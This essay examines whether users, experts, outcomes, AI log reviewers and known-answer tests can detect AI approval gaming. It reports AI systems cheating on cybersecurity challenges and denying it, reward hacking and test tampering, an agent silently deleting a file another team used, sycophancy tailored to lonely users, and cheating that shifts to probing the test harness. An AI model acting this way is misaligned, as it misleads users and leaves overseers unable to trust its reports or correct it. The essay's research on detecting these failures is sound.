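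Companies have good reasons to make chatbots more personal, but this gives a model more information it could use to win approval. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants, but accepts that such a model could also learn which emotional appeals work best on that user. Some evidence suggests that personal context already increases sycophancy. Besides the effect of a user's profile, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that earlier conversation with personal content raised inappropriate agreement even when it came from a different person. This suggests that models tend to agree more in personal settings generally, not only when they tailor answers to the user.

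Tailored gaming would defeat the method that worked in April 2025. Suppose a chatbot gives nothing but encouragement to a lonely baker who calls it the only one who believes in the plan, but warns a businesslike baker with the same plan about the renewal rate. Each answer looks reasonable to the person who receives it. If the first baker posts a screenshot, other people who paste in the plan will get the warning and probably decide that the encouraging reply was a fluke or that the baker had asked for it. Staff who repeat the prompt from a fresh account will get the warning too, so the screenshot will not seem to prove a fault, even though one good example is normally enough.

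The people who expose chatbots for fun are also the least likely to sound gullible or dependent. To find out whether a chatbot treats users who do sound that way differently, someone has to keep the plan the same and change only what the chatbot knows about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated patients. Two bakers could do this by exchanging their full conversation histories and whatever the chatbot remembers about them, but few people would want to give those to a stranger.

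## Whether expert users, outside tests and later outcomes cover what most users miss

People who favour early release can accept that most users miss wrong analysis and omitted caveats, and still expect developers to learn about these failures. Some users are accountants or lawyers who may spot them, and bad advice eventually has consequences. Developers can also have AI systems read the conversations, or test a model on questions with known answers.

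### Experts among the users

One reproducible example can be enough to prove a fault, so a single accountant among a million bakers could expose the bad profit forecast. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) gives this idea some support. In it, Shen and colleagues studied cases in which ordinary users discovered and publicised harmful behaviour in systems they used every day. They argue that even users who know nothing about the underlying algorithm can find faults that organised audits miss. In 2020, for example, Twitter users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and found that the site's automatic preview often showed only the white one.

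Users often look for algorithmic bias together. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes how users formed hypotheses about possible biases and tested them as a group, without anyone organising the work.

The Twitter users needed no training, because anyone could see which face the preview had kept. The people it left out also had good reason to look. Approval gaming is different because the person best placed to notice a gamed answer is usually the person it pleased, who has less reason to look. The research starts from faults that users did find, so it can't show how many they missed.

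Technical users mostly report faults that are hard to overlook. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a public database, contains 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, collected from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. The project's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* states that 17.2% of the reports involve destructive actions, 9.1% sycophancy and 1.2% tampering with tests. A language model sorted the reports, which are unverified. People tend to notice when an agent has destroyed something, whereas tampering with a test makes the agent's work look successful. The low figure for tampering could mean that agents rarely do it or that users rarely catch it.

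Accountants can expose the bakery forecast only if they receive forecasts like it. In the earlier worked example, users receive a million wrong analyses a day and send one report for every thousand faults they recognise. If 1 in 500 of those analyses goes to an accountant, and accountants check half of them and recognise the error in 80% of the ones they check, accountants alone would send 0.8 reports a day. The developer would almost certainly have one within a week. If accountants asked for such forecasts only a hundredth as often, they would send a report about once every four months.

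The lower figure seems more realistic. Accountants have little reason to ask a chatbot for a basic forecast, and when they do, they probably phrase the request differently. An accountant who mentions "deferred revenue", a term the baker has never heard, has already told the model how to treat prepaid subscriptions. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts ask chatbots the questions whose answers mislead non-experts.

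Experts may also be too trusting outside their own field. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the familiar example of a physicist who is amused by a newspaper's mistakes about physics, then trusts its foreign coverage.

Skilled people find more failures when someone pays them to look. The AI safety company Gray Swan offers prizes to people who can get past models' safeguards. Its November 2026 contest, described in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attracted 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. Only about a quarter of the contestants succeeded at all. They were looking for a particular kind of failure and could tell when they had found it, unlike someone who just wants a business plan reviewed.

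### What later outcomes reveal

People may discover that advice was bad by following it. They learn more when a bad outcome is much more likely after bad advice than after good advice.

Suppose a user thinks any given answer has a 10% chance of being bad. Bad code crashes 95% of the time, and good code crashes 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. After a crash, the user should raise the chance that the answer was bad from 10% to 68%. Now suppose that 50% of bakeries fail within three years after bad advice, and 40% fail after good advice. A baker whose business fails should raise the chance that the advice was bad only from 10% to 12%. The programmer also sees the crash within seconds, along with an error message, whereas the baker's business fails years later and the baker can reasonably blame the rent or the price of flour.

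Many bakeries together would provide better evidence. By the usual statistical standards, someone who followed about 390 bakers who got good advice and 390 who got bad advice would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot service has far more users than that. But the developer doesn't know which bakeries failed, and the bakers don't know what advice the others received. The developer could compare people who asked before and after an update, but it would have to follow them for three years and would probably replace the model several times in that period.

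Medical advice is also hard to judge by its outcome, because many illnesses get better by themselves. If a chatbot misdiagnoses a rash as an allergy, the user may take an antihistamine, recover within a week and give the chatbot the credit.

Even code gives quick feedback only on the cases someone runs. If the program that fooled a rater in Wen and colleagues' study had been in a real product, its error might have gone unnoticed for months, until a customer used it with unusual data.

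Mass use does help reveal faults that rarely cause harm but are easy to trace when they do, such as the missing lease clause. Most landlords will never invoke the clause, but a baker who receives three months' notice need only reread the review to see that it was left out. If this happened to 1% of a million bakers in a year, 10,000 people would have a reason to reread their reviews, and reports from a few of them would be enough to alert the developer.

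Wentworth's example of a slow outcome is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the fuel would not have shown the harm, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. The example is imperfect because people knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol, but it took decades to find out how much damage small doses did across whole populations. Quiet agreement could have a similar effect. If chatbots made people slightly more certain of themselves in every quarrel, nobody would have a single event to report.

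### AI systems that read the logs

Developers with access to usage logs don't have to wait for users to notice or report anything. A language model can read far more conversations than any staff could. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, for example, had Claude classify half a million. Reading the logs this way raises the share of answers checked, in the formula for reports, to nearly 1.

Even a poor reviewer could find far more than users do. In the worked example, users recognised only one omitted caveat in 5,000. A reviewer that read every answer and recognised 10% of the omissions would find 500 times as many.

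One small model managed about that rate in an experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, 2026). They gave language models 240 answer keys to review, each listing the English words that can express a particular meaning, according to the WordNet dictionary database. The models saw complete keys, keys with two wrong words added, and keys with two correct words deleted, and had to say which words to remove and which to add. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models.

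| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Unneeded additions per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The smallest model added words, but rarely the missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words, mainly by suggesting many more words overall.

Like a human reader, an AI reviewer has to think of an item before it can notice that the item is missing, and better judgement alone can't solve this. Chen and colleagues point out that even a reviewer who could judge any word perfectly couldn't certify a key as complete, because there might always be another word the reviewer hadn't thought of. If each round of review only removes wrong entries, more rounds won't add the missing ones.

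WordNet lacks some synonyms, so some of the "unneeded" additions may have been correct. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues gave 114 keys based on simple rules, such as "contains a double letter", to a stronger reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The reviewer could see all 15 candidate words, so it could find any omission by checking each one. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct keys and adding words to 54% of them.

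Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms from the successes. That leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance. On the WordNet keys, the figure for omissions was −27, because GPT-5.1 was more likely to add something to a complete key than to restore a deleted word.

This subtraction is probably too harsh. GPT-5.1 succeeded only if it named the deleted word, whereas any addition to a complete key counted as a false alarm, so its successes were not just luck. The false alarms would still be a serious problem for anyone who acted on its advice. If 50 of 1,000 keys each lacked one word, a reviewer with these rates would restore about 32 of the missing words and propose wrong additions to about 517 of the 950 complete keys.

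Newer models may do much better, especially if they reason before answering, which the main experiments did not allow. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before writing a rule-based list from scratch, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 out of 1. When they had models write sets of tests for computer programs, a task where no simple rule defines a complete answer, reasoning helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal but did not improve GPT-5.1's results.

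Conversation logs are in some ways harder to review than answer keys. No dictionary lists the caveats that a business review should contain, so the reviewer has to decide what matters as well as what is missing. If the baker never uploaded the lease, the log may contain nothing about the clause. But an important risk may be easier to think of than an obscure synonym, and the developer can ask specific questions, such as whether the lease allows early termination and whether the answer mentions it.

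Specific questions should help, because models judge individual items better than they produce complete lists. On the rule-based lists, the largest Qwen model scored 0.77 when it judged one word at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the correct words. But someone has to think of the questions. Lawyers can do this for leases because they know the usual traps, but it's much harder for requests that nobody anticipated.

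Logs could also reveal gaming that is tailored to each user. A reviewer with access to many conversations could find similar business plans from different bakers and check whether the chatbot warned the confident ones but only encouraged the lonely ones. Users can't make this comparison from their own conversations alone.

A log review may find few faults because the reviewers didn't look closely enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity challenges, in which a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Two earlier audits in the same area had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The three studies covered different models and counted different things, so most of the gap may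 not be due to closer reading. Still, a low figure from a quick review doesn't prove that a fault is rare.

The developer also can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

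### Tests with known answers

Testers who know the right answer beforehand don't have to recognise a fault from the text alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A real user would have seen only that there was more space. The testers could tell what had gone wrong because they had set up the store.

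This test is one of 25 scenarios that Gray Swan uses to measure reward hacking on ordinary tasks. Reward hacking rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models also differ from one another, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Users would struggle to make these comparisons from experience because they give models different tasks and rarely see the steps an agent took. Reward hacking isn't always approval gaming, but Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately.

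Some tests use criteria set in advance to assess behaviour that has no single right answer. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 such criteria and had a language model apply them to 48,540 simulated conversations with ten chatbots. The chatbots avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations overall, but in only 16.3% of those about learning and developing skills. Ordinary users may well miss this kind of fault, because a student whose chatbot does all the work still gets a good essay. In a sample of cases, the automated judge agreed with the majority of experts 83.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The judge is therefore useful but makes a fair number of mistakes, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

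Mathematics is the clearest case of a program catching errors that once took an expert to find. An error in a long proof can escape everyone except a few specialists, and sometimes they miss it too. If the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow logically. Confident wording doesn't affect the result, and a person with no mathematical training can run the check. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

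A similar check could cover parts of the bakery review. A short program could compare the income in each month of the forecast with the bread delivered by then. It would flag the accounting error every time, but it would not assess the lease.

Developers could have models write such checks, but these also need checking. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for programs, the tests often rejected correct programs. Tests from the Qwen and Llama models rejected between 58% and 90% of correct programs, mostly because the model had worked out the wrong expected result. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a known correct program brought the rate down to about 5% or less, but left few sets. Running the correct program and copying its results into the tests worked better, raising the share of usable sets from 21% to 69% for one model. The models were good at choosing what to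 test, but needed an outside source for the answers. That source isn't always available, and someone who already has a correct program or forecast may not need the chatbot's.

Known-answer tests, AI reviewers and proof checkers all extend detection without needing more users. If a model makes the accounting error in 1% of forecasts, a tester who knows the right treatment and requests 500 forecasts has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, however many people use the service. Mass use can still show developers what to test for, as the complaints about OpenAI's April 2025 update did.

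### Wentworth's argument that feedback hides problems

Wentworth's essay is about whether people can make very advanced AI safe by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He accepts that this works well in most technical fields, and thinks humanity will probably survive if it works for AI. He therefore wants researchers to focus on cases where it fails, including those where people can't see the problem.

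Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors while the product gradually gets worse for customers. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among methods for aligning AI because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. Selection by fallible raters is enough to cause this, even if the AI is neither clever nor deceptive.

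Another of his examples is an omitted caveat. Someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works as promised and spreads around the world, but nobody has asked the model whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes. Millions of satisfied users wouldn't reveal the danger, and neither would any test of how well the generator produces power.

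Asking an adviser what to worry about may not help either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the stranger's work is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, and hearing them debate wouldn't change that. Any developer that relies on experts or AI reviewers in a field its own staff don't understand has the same problem.

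Critics replied that iteration does not simply work or fail, because RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so whether it helps depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them. He thinks extra research on RLHF would make the difference between success and failure only in rare cases. The critics think such cases are more common, partly because finding particular failures early can lead to better techniques.

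Others argued that society already has ways of dealing with hidden failures. Companies that serve people badly lose customers, governments lose elections, and the law can intervene when an organisation behaves badly enough. These corrections have often worked, but most depend on somebody noticing poor results, which buyers of credence goods often can't do.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether careful iteration on an AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training could produce one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author is not very satisfied with the answer and thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless.

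For approval gaming, Wentworth seems right about the mechanism but too pessimistic about what developers can do. A test with a known answer can find some faults that raters miss, because it doesn't depend on their judgement. Wentworth agrees that making hidden problems visible is one of the main ways forward, which is why he values research into models' internal workings.

Developers can repeat the executive's mistake if they train a model to pass the new test, since the model may learn to pass without losing the fault. Instructions can have a similar effect. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and threatened them with automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions out of training data by keeping them private, which prevents models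 from memorising the answers. But if a developer keeps adjusting a model until its score improves, the model may still learn to do well on that kind of test.
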